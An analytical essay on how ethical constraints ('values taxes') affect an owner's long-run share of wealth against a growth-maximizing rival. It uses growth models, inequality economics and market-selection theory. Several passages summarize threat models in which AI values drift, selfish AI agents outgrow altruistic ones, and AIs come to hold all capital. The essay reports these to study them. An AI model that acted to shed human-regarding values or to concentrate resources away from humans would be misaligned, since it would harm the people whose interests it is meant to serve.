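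The defender falls behind only if he spends a larger fraction of his wealth on defence than his rival spends on weapons. Suppose the rival spends 1% of his wealth on weapons each year. If one dollar of defence stops one dollar of weapons, two owners who start equal both spend 1% and stay equal. A defender who starts with half his rival's wealth has to spend 2% of his own at first. That fraction rises as he falls further behind, and he goes bankrupt after about 69 years. If one dollar of defence stops ten dollars of weapons, the defender's share of their combined wealth grows as long as he starts with more than a tenth of his rival's wealth.

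The defender could spend less by making people easier to protect. Christiano thinks that storing humans and reviving them later would work as a last resort, though most people would hate a world that required it. Manipulation is harder to guard against, because the safest defence is to stop talking to anyone outside a tightly controlled environment. He thinks people might accept physical isolation but would mind losing contact with each other much more. An owner who cuts himself off may also miss out on trade and new ideas, and if he loses a constant fraction of his returns that way, the loss is a recurring drag on the growth of his wealth.

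### Refusing harmful methods

When a harmful method raises the return on all of a rival's wealth, the wealth of anyone who refuses to use it grows more slowly than the rival's. For example, if the method earns 5.5% and the next best earns 5%, the wealth of an owner who refuses grows 9% more slowly.

Many harmful methods have a more limited effect. A rival who seizes a piece of land gains once, and an owner who won't do the same falls behind once, but his wealth can still grow as fast as his rival's. Battery cages raise profits only in the egg business, and an egg farmer who objects to them can invest in something else. If the egg business grows more slowly than the economy, the profit he gives up becomes a shrinking fraction of his wealth. The cost also ends if someone finds a harmless method that works as well.

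The cost of following a general rule against lying, cheating and stealing, Carlsmith's example, is less likely to fade as a business grows, because a larger business makes more deals and so has more chances to cheat. A harmful method may become obsolete, but the one that replaces it may be harmful too. A scrupulous owner then earns lower returns than he otherwise could for as long as new harmful methods keep appearing that are more profitable than anything he is willing to do.

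Scruples may cost nothing, or even be profitable, because people prefer to deal with someone they can trust. Carlsmith notes that people often cite the success of liberal societies over the past hundred years as evidence for this. He considers the evidence weak because societies have tried only a small part of the possible political strategies. An audience member at his talk objected that an owner with bad values might have scruples too. Carlsmith agreed that a good owner is not at a disadvantage against every possible rival, and said he had chosen the most worrying one.

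### The welfare of AI workers

If AI workers can suffer, an owner who cares about them may give them rest or better conditions. The number of workers rises with his wealth, so this cost doesn't automatically shrink as a share of his wealth. If their welfare takes up 2% of their working time and they produce his whole return, his wealth grows at 98% of the rate of an otherwise identical rival's. The ratio of his wealth to the rival's then halves every time the rival's wealth doubles 50 times.

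He might instead find a design that makes the workers content without making them less productive. He would pay for the research once and could then make as many such workers as he liked.

The harder case is an owner who wants his workers to be conscious because he values consciousness. Carlsmith compares consciousness to holidays, which a very demanding employer grants only as far as they help the work. If unconscious workers are cheaper to run, the owner who insists on conscious ones pays more for every worker he adds. Carlsmith thinks it is an open question whether any mind intelligent enough to model itself and the world is conscious. If so, a rival's workers are conscious too, and insisting on consciousness costs the owner nothing extra, although treating the workers well still might.

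### Keeping values from changing

An owner who wants his AI to serve the same values a thousand years from now has to make sure those values don't change as the AI copies and improves itself. Carlsmith points out that a rival who doesn't mind such changes avoids this expense.

Keeping copies exact should cost very little. Computers can compare several copies of a file and correct errors, which makes accidental changes far rarer than mutations in living things. Suppose these checks use up a billionth of every return. This cost compounds, so in theory the owner's share of wealth tends to zero, but the ratio of his wealth to his rival's halves only once for every billion times the rival's wealth doubles.

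Checking a new design costs more, because the owner can't compare it with an approved original. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* reports that preparing GPT-3 to follow instructions took about nine months, but reusing data and code later cut this to about three for a fairly good model. According to the essay, though, the same techniques will probably stop working at some point on more capable systems. The owner would then have to develop new checks, which would be a drag if they took a constant fraction of his time or money in each generation.

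Christiano worried less about values changing from one human generation to the next. He thought there was a good chance that machines would be making most decisions within 60 years, after which people could choose whether to hand over control to a new generation.

Two theoretical papers use stylized models, not measurements of real systems, to suggest what could happen if the checks failed. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) models an economy in which AI agents divide resources between themselves and humans, and natural selection changes the agents' preferences. Mutants that give less to humans quickly replace agents that are simply altruistic. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), AI systems grow in proportion to the resources they keep. If even one of them cares little enough about humans, the human share falls in finite time to a level that gives people no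 more than they consumed before AI.

In these models, giving to humans is a recurring cost, so AIs that give less grow faster. If an owner's AI population includes a few of these, they could outgrow the AIs that share his values and come to dominate his fortune, even if the fortune as a whole keeps up with his rival's. *Interactive Alignment* asks whether a different design could prevent this, such as agents that enforce generosity in others, as some humans do within their groups.

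### Reflecting before acting

An owner who stops once to work out what he values is delayed only once, but a long delay can be very expensive. A ten-year delay costs him 39% of his relative wealth at a return of 5%, and more than 99% at a return of 50%. His share levels off afterward in both cases, but at the 50% return he has little wealth left to act on his conclusions.

He can avoid most of this cost if he keeps gathering what Christiano calls flexible influence while he thinks. This approach fails for choices that can't wait. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk suggested that a race to launch space probes could put people who want to reflect more at a disadvantage. Wei Dai, replying to Christiano, argued that some highly consequential decisions might have to be made early.

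An owner who reflects before every decision is delayed each time, and if he must also understand each plan, he loses the good plans he can't understand. Wei Dai compared this to a person playing chess against a superhuman AI. The player can see that his opponent is getting the better positions, but he can't stop this unless he lets his own AI choose the moves. His disadvantage recurs at every move, and approving moves faster wouldn't remove it.

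Caution may recover some of the time and money spent on it. Suppose an owner spends 1% of his wealth each year on caution and thereby avoids accidents that would halve his fortune once every fifty years on average. His reckless rival saves the 1% but loses about 1.4% a year to accidents, so the cautious owner's share rises in the long run. This holds only if the accidents hit the rival alone. If they reduce both fortunes equally, the rival benefits just as much from the other owner's caution without paying for it.

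*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI that helps humans. In its model, helping puts an AI at a disadvantage in normal times, but humans help AI recover from shocks. Selection can therefore favour an AI lineage that mixes helpful and selfish behaviour over one that is always helpful or always selfish. This advantage depends on humans being able to tell which AIs have helped them. If they reward and restore selfish AIs just as readily, helping is only a disadvantage.

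## What if returns depend on how much an owner already has?

The results so far assume that small and large fortunes earn the same rate of return, so a one-time loss leaves an owner proportionally as far behind later as it did at first. If smaller fortunes earned a higher rate, the burdened owner would gradually make up the loss. If larger fortunes did, he would keep falling further behind even though he paid only once.

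### Three kinds of growth

Let an owner's wealth W grow at a speed of aW^p per year, where a is a constant and p, the returns exponent, describes how growth depends on wealth. The rate of return is the speed divided by the wealth, or aW^(p−1). At p = 1, every fortune earns the rate a, and the earlier formulas hold. At p = 1/2, a fortune four times as large earns half the rate, and at p = 2 it earns four times the rate.

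When p is not 1, a power of wealth changes in a straight line over time:

W^(1−p) = W₀^(1−p) + (1 − p)at

At p = 1/2, that power is the square root. Suppose both owners have 100 and one loses 20%. The square roots of 100 and 80 are 10 and 8.94, and since both roots grow at the same speed, they stay 1.06 apart. When the other owner has 10,000, the owner who lost 20% has about 9,790, or 98% as much. When the other has a million, the gap has grown from 20 to about 2,100, but the owner who lost 20% now has 99.8% as much.

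A drag of τ cuts the speed of growth to (1 − τ)aW^p. After enough time, the starting fortunes hardly matter, and the odds approach (1 − τ)^(1/(1−p)). For a 10% drag at p = 1/2, this is 0.81. The drag is permanent, but the rival's larger fortune earns a lower rate of return, which exactly offsets the drag at odds of 0.81.

At p = 2, the power is the reciprocal, 1/W, which reaches zero on a definite date. Wealth would be infinite on that date, so the formula can describe real fortunes only for a limited period. Suppose the rival has 1 and the burdened owner has 0.9 after a one-time loss of 10%. When the rival has 10, the burdened owner has 4.7. When the rival has 100, he has 8.3, and his wealth approaches 9 as the rival's grows without limit. His odds therefore tend to zero, even though he paid only once and both fortunes grow by the same rule.

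A 10% drag does about the same damage here. If both owners start with equal wealth, the burdened owner has 5.3 when the rival has 10, and 9.2 when the rival has 100. When returns rise this steeply with wealth, any early disadvantage soon becomes decisive, and it matters little whether the cost recurs.

The table gives the long-run odds for two owners who start with equal wealth.

| Returns exponent | After a one-time loss λ | With a drag τ | With a yearly levy m |
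|---|---|---|---|
| p below 1 | return to 1 | settle at (1 − τ)^(1/(1−p)) | tend to zero |
| p = 1 | stay at 1 − λ | tend to zero | tend to zero |
| p above 1 | tend to zero | tend to zero | tend to zero |

A yearly levy still reduces an owner's share of wealth when his rate of return falls as he gets richer. His wealth stops growing once that rate has fallen to the fixed rate of the levy, while his rival's wealth continues to grow.

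The effect of a head start also depends on p. When p is below 1, the effect fades over time. At p = 1, a head start only delays the decline that a drag causes. At p = 2, it can outweigh a drag permanently, because an owner who starts with 20% more wealth and bears a 10% drag still takes off before his rival does. The humans in Christiano's example, who start with 99% of all resources, would then end up with nearly everything despite the drag.

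### Separate economies

Returns diminish when an owner keeps adding capital to a limited supply of something else, such as labour, as in Solow's growth model. Suppose each owner has a separate economy, like two countries that neither trade with nor lend to each other. Let α be the capital share, the fraction of income that goes to the owners of capital. In the usual version of the model, 1% more capital raises output by α percent, so if α is a third, doubling output takes eight times as much capital.

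*Is Piketty's “Second Law of Capitalism” Fundamental?* (Krusell and Smith, 2014) gives the textbook result that the ratio of capital to yearly output settles at s/(g + δ), where s is the fraction of output saved, g is the economy's growth rate and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. A drag that takes a tenth of what the burdened owner would have invested lowers this ratio by a tenth. His capital falls by more than a tenth, because his output falls too. In the long run, the ratio of his capital to his rival's is (1 − τ)^(1/(1−α)), the same formula as before with the capital share α in place of p.

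The next table shows this ratio for a 10% drag if the two economies start out equal and on their long-run paths. It uses Krusell and Smith's rough figures of 3% for growth and 5% for wear.

| Capital share | After 50 years | After 500 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.035 | 0.00003 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.018 | 0 |

In every row, the burdened owner's relative capital at first falls by 0.8% a year. The capital share determines how long the fall continues. After ten years the ratio is 0.94 with a capital share of a third and 0.92 with a capital share of 1, so the final outcome is hard to predict from the early figures. With a share of 0.99 the drag technically has a level effect, but the ratio falls almost to zero before it settles. Automation that raises the capital share from a third to almost 1 would turn a modest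 level effect into something close to a growth effect.

The table's last row uses the model from Rebelo's *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth* (1990), in which a difference in policy can make one country grow faster than another forever. This requires a "core" of capital goods that people can produce without using, directly or indirectly, anything they can't accumulate, such as land. Robots that build more robots from abundant materials and energy would be an example. A 10% drag permanently lowers the burdened owner's growth from 3% to 2.2% a year. That is a loss of more than a quarter, rather than 10%, because he still has to replace everything that wears out.

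King and Rebelo found in *Public Policy and Economic Growth* that raising the income tax rate by 10% can harm welfare 40 times as much in basic models of this newer kind as in the basic version of Solow's. However, Krusell and Smith note that the consensus among empirical growth researchers is that capital alone does not sustain growth. The first row of the table is a much more plausible description of economies up to now than the last.

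### Saved wages

Most owners invest in the same markets, so if one of them accumulates more capital, the return falls for all of them. The lower return doesn't help an owner who is behind catch up, but wages can. Stiglitz (2015), in *New Theoretical Perspectives on the Distribution of Income and Wealth among Individuals*, explains the mechanism, which he first worked out in the 1960s. If a family saves a fraction s of all its income, its wealth grows at the rate sr + sw/W, where r is the return, w the family's wage and W its wealth. Saved wages add proportionally more to a small fortune than to a large one, so families with the same wage, saving rate and return end up equally rich, however unequal they were at the start.

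A drag prevents full equality, but the owners' shares still settle. Suppose two owners earn the same wage, which grows by 3% a year, and a 5% return on their wealth. The rival saves 50% of his income, and the burdened owner saves 45%, a 10% drag. Each fortune settles at s/(g − sr) times the yearly wage, where s is the saving rate, g is the growth rate of wages and r is the return. The rival ends up with 100 times the wage and the burdened owner with 60 times, or 37.5% of their combined wealth. Without wages, their fortunes would grow by 2.5% and 2.25% a year, and the burdened owner's share would tend to zero.

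The protection from wages takes a long time to show. If both owners start with 100 times the yearly wage, the burdened owner has 79% as much as his rival after a century if they earn wages, and 78% if they don't. After five centuries, he has 61% as much with wages and 29% without.

A growth maximizer saves everything, so at a 5% return his fortune would outgrow a wage that rises by 3% a year. His wealth can settle at a fixed multiple of the wage only if the return falls below the growth rate of wages. In Stiglitz's model it does, because capital becomes less productive as it becomes abundant relative to labour. At a return of 2.5%, the growth maximizer's wealth would settle at 200 times the yearly wage, and the wealth of an owner with a 10% drag would settle at 120 times.

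This works even if wages are a small part of income. In both examples, they make up only a sixth of the rival's income. If they made up a tenth, the burdened owner's odds would settle at 0.47, and if they made up a hundredth, at 0.08. The odds approach zero only if the wage share also approaches zero.

Stiglitz also analyses an economy in which workers save nothing and the owners of capital save only out of profits. If all owners save the same fraction, their relative wealth never changes. If the fractions differ, the wealth of the families with the highest saving rate grows without bound relative to the others', and those families eventually own everything. The return on capital falls along the way, but equally for everyone, so the families who save less don't catch up. This is the basic result for a drag, in an economy where owners can't save from wages.

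### Full automation

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to keep growing, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until wars or wasteful heirs interrupt it. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about an economy that can automate all work.

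In the past, capital has needed labour to be productive. When people make more hammers than there are workers to use them, hammers lose value and labour gains it, so accumulating capital lowers returns and raises wages. Trammell and Patel argue that one owner who accumulates more capital earns more, but if all owners keep doing so, returns can fall so far that together they earn less than before. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They also point out that the richest economies have grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries, whereas better technology should have made growth accelerate permanently if capital could sustain growth on its own.

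Once machines can do every job, extra machines stay productive because they no longer need workers to run them, and the share of income that goes to their owners approaches 100%. Accumulation by the rich then stops raising wages relative to profits, so wages no longer keep shares of wealth from diverging.

If everyone then saved the same fraction, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks, income inequality would stabilize at an extreme level. Trammell and Patel suggest a Gini coefficient of about 0.95, on a scale where 0 means that everyone has the same income and 1 means that one person has all of it. The figure for the United States is now 0.42 before redistribution, and the highest on record for any country is 0.63. But if some people persistently save more than others, whether because of a recurring values tax or for some other reason, they keep getting richer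 relative to everyone else.

One-time losses would also become harder to reverse. Today, an heir who wastes the family fortune, or his children, can work and save to rebuild it. With full automation, Trammell and Patel argue, recovering from such a splurge would be almost impossible. Spending the fortune on a good cause would have the same effect on the family's share of wealth.

### Objections to the automation argument

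In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) objects that a high capital share is very different from a share of 100%. For labour's share to vanish, people must have no comparative advantage in any task, or capital must outgrow labour without limit. Capital can grow without limit only if an additional machine always earns enough to cover its loss of value and make saving for it worthwhile, however many machines already exist. If land or anything else eventually becomes scarce, accumulation stops, and the capital share may level off at 60%, 70% or 80%.

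This makes a large difference to a burdened owner. If his economy and his rival's were separate and the capital share stayed at 80%, a 10% drag would leave him with 59% as much capital as his rival. With a capital share of 70%, he would have 70% as much.

Albrecht also expects fast progress to make machines lose value quickly, because next year's model will be better. He considers a loss of 30% a year plausible for the most advanced AI hardware. If savers also want 3% a year for waiting, new machines must earn 33% a year to be worth buying, and this must stay true forever. Few people would be confident of that, though nobody knows how productive self-replicating machinery could be.

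Rapid obsolescence would also make some values taxes heavier. Suppose machines earn 40% a year and lose 30% of their value, so a fully reinvested fortune grows by 10%. If an owner's scruples cost him a tenth of those earnings, he gets 36% and his fortune grows by 6%, which reduces its growth rate by 40%.

The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises, and calls it basic math. He doubts the premises, especially that humans would go on owning most capital and that courts would protect property on the scale of galaxies. If the law let AI systems own property, he expects they would end up with all the capital, because AIs instructed to maximize returns would earn the most. A commenter on the essay expected the same outcome because rapid change creates new kinds of capital, and AIs would know better than humans which kinds to buy.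 Humans' lower returns would then come from a lack of knowledge rather than a values tax, but would reduce their share in the same way.

These objections weaken the forecast about human society more than they weaken the result about two owners. If AI systems hold the wealth, the ones that reinvest more will still outgrow the others.

The critics also disagree about policy with Trammell and Patel, who conclude that a global tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes, would be essentially the only way to limit inequality. Such a tax lowers the after-tax return as a fortune grows, which is like lowering p below 1. In Stiglitz's model of owners who live off profits, even a slightly progressive tax makes the wealth of owners with equal saving rates converge. A flat tax wouldn't be enough where larger investors earn higher returns. According to Trammell and Patel, a flat consumption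 tax that funds equal payments to everyone would slow the concentration of capital but not stop it.

Albrecht replies that people would save less under a capital tax, which would mean fewer machines and, as long as people still work alongside them, lower wages. That is a reason to worry about workers' incomes, but it doesn't show that the tax would fail to stabilize shares at unequal levels. Zvi similarly says that redistribution can obviously reduce inequality. The mobility of capital is probably a greater obstacle. Trammell and Patel expect automation to make capital easier to move, since robot factories could operate in places with no workers, perhaps even in international waters or space.

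### When larger fortunes earn more

The basic result for a one-time loss fails in the opposite direction if larger fortunes earn higher returns, because the loss then also lowers the owner's later returns. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010. One reason for such differences, according to Stiglitz, is that research into investments costs the same whether the investor then puts in a thousand dollars or a billion, so it pays a rich investor to do more of it.

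Trammell and Patel add that private firms, in which most people can't invest, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. AI might make it easier for small savers to pool their money or to judge what a private firm is worth. Trammell and Patel doubt that the gap in returns will disappear, and think it even less likely that the poor will earn higher returns than the rich.

If richer owners earn moderately higher returns, a small loss still takes a long time to become a large one. For example, if an owner with ten times as much wealth earns 6% instead of 5%, the returns exponent is about 1.08. If two equally wealthy owners start at a 5% return and one loses 10% of his wealth, the ratio of his wealth to his rival's falls from 0.9 to 0.5 after about 213 years. By then, his rival's wealth has doubled 34 times.

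That calculation assumes returns rise with an owner's absolute wealth, so everyone's return goes up as the world gets richer. Access to the best investments may instead depend on being richer than other people. If a tenfold lead always adds one percentage point to an owner's return, the same loss takes about 434 years to reduce the odds to a half. In both cases, a one-time cost keeps lowering the owner's share.

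Wages and rising returns can also work against each other. In the earlier example, an owner saves half of his income while wages grow by 3%. Suppose that only owners with more than 70 times the yearly wage can earn 5%, while everyone else earns 4%. A rich owner's wealth then settles at 100 times the yearly wage, and a poorer owner's at 50 times. If the rich owner loses 20% of his wealth, he falls to 80 times the yearly wage and eventually returns to 100. If he loses 40%, he falls to 60, can no longer earn the higher return, and declines to 50, so his loss grows to 50% and becomes permanent. He fully recovers from a one-time loss only if it leaves him above 70 times the yearly wage.

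Differences in saving can divide families in the same way. In *Pareto Superiority of Unegalitarian Equilibria in Stiglitz' Model of Wealth Distribution*, Bourguignon (1981) showed that if families save a rising fraction of their income as they get richer, a stable division into a rich class and a poor class can be possible as well as an equal outcome. Which outcome a society reaches can depend on where it starts.

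### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A one-time loss gets worse only when an owner's growth rate depends on the size of his own holdings. Much faster growth alone does not make it worse. Such dependence is more likely for a country that controls its own technology and industry than for a private investor.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which describes itself as speculative, suggests that AI that can do all mental and physical work might make a country grow faster as its economy gets larger, because the country could use its output to make more workers, which would produce more output. The paper illustrates this with a formula equivalent to p = 2, under which the largest economy eventually produces over 99% of the world's output. It notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

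Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest, because each country's growth then depends on the size of its whole trading bloc. If the others trade among themselves, a country with a quarter of world output can't outgrow them. It needs more than half. If a bloc with 60% of world output doesn't trade with the rest, and p = 2 on both sides, its share rises to 86% by the time its output has grown tenfold and to 98% by the time its output has grown a hundredfold.

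The United States produces about 25% of world output. Forethought points out that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and estimates that a similar increase would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, so they could form a majority bloc without increasing their share.

No country can make everything it needs, so cutting off trade would reduce its output. Without foreign suppliers, the United States would have to rediscover how to make the machines that print advanced chips. Forethought imagines that a sudden break might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. If output later doubled every few weeks, it would soon recover, and a leading country might accept the temporary loss in return for lasting dominance. It could also reduce trade gradually, or threaten a break to negotiate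 terms that let it keep pulling ahead.

Allies would have reason to hesitate before joining such a bloc. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could prevent a split within its borders.

So a country that gives up a little growth for the sake of its values could fall from just above half of world output to just below it. If trade between it and the rest of the world then stopped, its share would keep shrinking, even if it never gave up anything again. Forethought considers the same dynamics possible but unlikely for a single company. If a company acquired $1 trillion of machinery while the rest of the world had $400 trillion, and its machinery doubled every month, it would overtake everyone else in nine months.

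### Copying the leader

Forethought's most serious doubt concerns the spread of technology. Those behind can buy, copy or steal discoveries that the leader had to make. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods partly by adopting existing technology, and the Chinese company DeepSeek built on American methods when it trained its R1 model. Other countries can also take a robot apart to learn how it works.

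The leader could also profit from helping the others. An American company with superhuman AI would have plenty of mental labour but would still need factories, materials and workers, most of which are in other countries. For example, Forethought expects the company's AI to instruct workers in German factories, which would then produce the first new robots there. Competition between AI companies might even leave most of the gains with the factory owners. To prevent this, a government would have to block sales that its own companies want to make, which would reduce the country's current income. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leader could outgrow the world only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely case is a bloc of the United States and its allies that extends current export controls on AI chips.

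Fast enough copying can turn a drag into a level effect. Suppose a country that falls behind can close 2% of the gap each year, measured in logarithms. At a growth rate of 5%, a 10% drag lowers its growth by half a percentage point a year, and its odds settle at 0.78, where copying offsets the drag. If growth speeds up to 50% and copying doesn't speed up, the odds settle at 0.08. So the speed of copying has to be judged relative to growth, and past rates of catching up may be a poor guide.

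The leader could also lose its advantage once it runs out of discoveries to make, because the others would then learn the same technology and catch up. Forethought suggests that the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space first, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources.

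Trammell and Patel give a reason to expect poor countries to catch up less after full automation, even if technology spreads freely. Poor countries have grown quickly because foreign equipment and know-how made their underused workers much more productive. If workers are no longer needed, a country that copies the leader's robots earns the same return on each robot but still owns fewer of them. Its relative wealth then neither falls further nor recovers, as at p = 1, unless a drag keeps reducing it. Copying also wouldn't remove a drag that comes from refusing a harmful method, because the owner already knows how to use that method.

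## Do markets drive out owners who save less or earn less?

Most of the growth models above assume that each owner saves a fixed fraction of income. Real owners choose how much to spend and what to invest in, and they may choose differently when returns change. Since the 1920s, economists have studied who ends up with the wealth when owners make these choices.

Whether markets drive out an owner depends heavily on his discount rate, the yearly rate at which he marks down future enjoyment. At a rate of 2%, an enjoyment a year away counts about 2% less than the same enjoyment today. An owner who cares more about people alive now than about the distant future has a high discount rate, while a rival who cares only about the distant future has a very low one. Impatience can therefore be a values tax, although altruists who care as much about future people as about present ones may be unusually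 patient.

### The most patient owner

Frank Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) imagined families that live forever and differ only in their discount rates. If the interest rate is above a family's discount rate, the family saves, and its spending rises each year. If the interest rate is below it, the family's spending falls each year as it uses up its capital and goes into debt. Spending stops changing only when a family is so rich that more money would add nothing to its happiness, which Ramsey called bliss, or so poor that it can barely stay alive. In equilibrium, society is therefore divided in two, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

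Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of this result for families who earn wages and can't borrow against them. In the steady state, the interest rate equals the discount rate of the most patient family, which owns all the capital. At that rate, less patient families don't want to hold savings, so they live on their wages.

In Stiglitz's model, poorer families catch up by saving part of their wages, but only because every family saves a fixed fraction of its income. In Becker's model, impatient families choose to save nothing, so their wages support them but don't restore their share of wealth.

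### How fast the impatient fall behind

The speed is easiest to work out for logarithmic utility, where a 1% rise in spending adds the same satisfaction at every level of wealth. An extra dollar is then worth 1/c to someone who spends c. The owner's discount factor, β, is the value today of a unit of satisfaction one year from now, so an extra dollar in year t is worth βᵗ/c to him today, where c is his spending that year.

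Suppose both owners can buy claims to a dollar in year t at the same price, q. Each moves his spending between years until the last dollar he pays brings the same satisfaction whichever year he buys it for. So βᵗ/c = kq, where k is a constant that differs between the owners. Dividing one owner's equation by the other's gives

c_B/c_R = K·(β_B/β_R)ᵗ

where B is the burdened owner, R is his rival and K depends on their starting wealth. The price has cancelled out, and the rate of return with it.

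If the rival discounts at 2% a year and the burdened owner at 2.5%, both compounded continuously, the ratio of the burdened owner's consumption to the rival's falls as e^(−0.005t) and halves every 139 years. The ratio of two fortunes would fall equally fast if one grew at 5% and the other at 4.5% because of a 10% drag on its return. An owner with logarithmic utility spends a constant fraction of his wealth each year, equal to his discount rate. The rival therefore spends 2% and the burdened owner 2.5%, and the ratio of their wealth falls at the same rate as the ratio of their consumption.

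The extra half a percent is a yearly levy, so it stays the same when returns rise, while a drag grows with them. If AI greatly raises returns, being slightly less patient will therefore matter much less than refusing a method that raises returns by a tenth.

### Owners who earn less

An owner can also lose everything by earning less, even if he is as patient as his rival. Suppose both discount the future at 3% a year, the economy has stopped growing, and the return has settled at 3%, so the rival keeps his wealth constant. A drag that takes 10% of the other owner's return leaves him with 2.7%. He still spends 3% of his wealth a year, so his fortune shrinks by 0.3% a year and halves every 231 years. If he reinvested everything the drag left him, it could only slow his growth, but here it reduces the reward for saving enough that he runs down his capital.

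Best and Dogra (2023), in *Capital Management and Wealth Inequality*, found a similar decline in a model where households are equally patient and able and differ only in their starting wealth. If managing money full-time raises the return by five percentage points, it earns an extra $50 million a year on a billion dollars but only $500 on $10,000. Because management takes time, the rich manage their capital and the poor work for wages. The rich accumulate capital until their return falls to the level at which they stop. Most people earn less than that return and spend their capital until none is left.

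In this model, a smaller advantage from managing money widens the gap between capitalists and workers. If full-time management adds only half a point, a household has to be much richer before the work is worth doing, so the poorest capitalist is even further above the workers. Best and Dogra suggest that cheap index funds could increase inequality in this way, but leave open how much of the rise in American inequality this explains. In some versions of the model, an equal distribution of wealth can also last until a few people become rich.

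The mechanism works only if a small investor can't buy a rich investor's plan. If everyone had an equally good AI adviser, as in the world Astral Codex Ten described, small fortunes would earn the same return as large ones. But an owner who turned down the best plan because of his values would still earn less.

### Beliefs and survival

Economists long assumed that competition removes people who make bad decisions. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that firms that maximize returns prosper and expand, whether or not their managers calculate anything, while the rest lose resources. Others argued that investors with the best forecasts would likewise accumulate wealth until prices reflected their views. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, call this the market selection hypothesis and note that for a long time nobody formally investigated whether it was true.

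The clearest results concern complete markets, where people can bet on or insure against any event. Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2000 that if any of the equally patient investors in such a market have correct expectations, only they survive. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) extended the analysis to every allocation in which nobody can gain without someone else losing, and found that patience and beliefs alone determine who survives.

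When events are independent draws from fixed odds, both qualities can be combined in a single number, the survival index:

s = ln β − Σ p·ln(p/b)

Here p is the true probability of each event and b is the probability the investor assigns to it. The sum, known as relative entropy, is zero if his beliefs are correct and rises as they get worse. Any investor whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning that his consumption tends to zero.

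A coin toss shows how the cost of a wrong belief builds up. Suppose a fair coin is tossed once a year, and investors with logarithmic utility divide their savings between heads and tails in proportion to the probabilities they believe in. One puts 50% on each and the other puts 55% on heads. The second investor's wealth relative to the first's rises by 10% after each head and falls by 10% after each tail. After one head and one tail, it is 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of what it was, a loss of about 0.5% a year. Discounting at 2.5% instead of 2% would reduce it about as fast. So if the second investor's discount rate were a full percentage point lower than the first's, he would drive the first out of the market despite being wrong about the coin.

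An owner may know that the coin is fair and still put 55% on heads because he approves of the business that heads pays for. He falls behind just as fast as someone who makes the same bet for any other reason. Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that if one investor's rule for saving and investing always gives the highest expected growth in his share of wealth, he eventually owns everything, whether or not he chose the rule rationally. They compare such rules to an organism's visible traits, which natural selection acts on regardless of the underlying genes.

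Learning can cost investors wealth too. Among investors who start out ignorant and update their beliefs correctly, those with more unknown quantities to estimate learn more slowly, and their share of wealth eventually shrinks toward zero. The decline slows as they learn but never stops. With one extra quantity to estimate, an investor's relative wealth falls roughly as 1/√t, halving each time the elapsed time quadruples.

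### When patience and accuracy are not enough

These results assume that total output stays within fixed bounds. If it grows, survival also depends on γ, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to an owner as he gets richer. When his spending doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to him if γ = 1 (logarithmic utility) and a quarter as much if γ = 2. To keep his spending growing at the same rate g as the economy, an owner with discount rate ρ needs a return of ρ + γg. The owner who needs the lowest return eventually drives out the others, because he keeps accumulating wealth at returns too low for them to keep up.

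One owner has a discount rate of 2% and γ = 2, and another has a discount rate of 2.5% and γ = 1.5. Without growth, the first needs a lower return and drives out the second. At 1% growth, the two are evenly matched. At 3% growth, the first needs a return of 8% and the second only 7%, so the second drives out the first despite being less patient. He would do so even with a 10% drag on his return, which would raise the return he needs to 7.8%.

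Incomplete markets allow a different exception. Blume and Easley construct an example with a single asset, which doubles an investor's money each period. One investor knows this, but another believes his money will triple, and his optimism makes him save more. If they start with equal wealth, the well-informed investor has less than 2% of their combined wealth after ten periods. He can't profit from the other's mistake because no security lets him bet against it. If there were one, the optimist would be driven out instead. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but it shows that a false belief can keep an owner rich if it leads him to save more. A burdened owner who is too hopeful about future returns might benefit in the same way.

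Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, found that even without missing markets, investors with less accurate beliefs can survive alongside the others or end up with all the wealth, for a broad range of plausible parameter values. The standard theory uses one number for both how much an investor dislikes risk and how much he dislikes postponing his spending, though someone may hate gambling and be quite willing to wait. QuantEcon's lecture *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* identifies the separation of these attitudes as the key mechanism. With the two separated, an optimist holds more of the risky assets and collects the extra return they pay. If he is also willing to wait, his high expectations make him save more.

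So whether markets drive out a burdened owner depends on more than the size of his drag. But these exceptions require higher saving or higher returns, so they don't protect an owner who differs from his rival only in losing part of every return.

### Luck

Two owners who hold different investments will have different luck. Suppose the gap between their yearly returns has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the burdened owner's fortune grows half a percentage point a year more slowly on average. After t years, his slower growth has shifted the logarithm of the ratio of their fortunes by 0.005t against him, and chance has typically moved it by 0.2√t in either direction. The two amounts are equal after 1,600 years.

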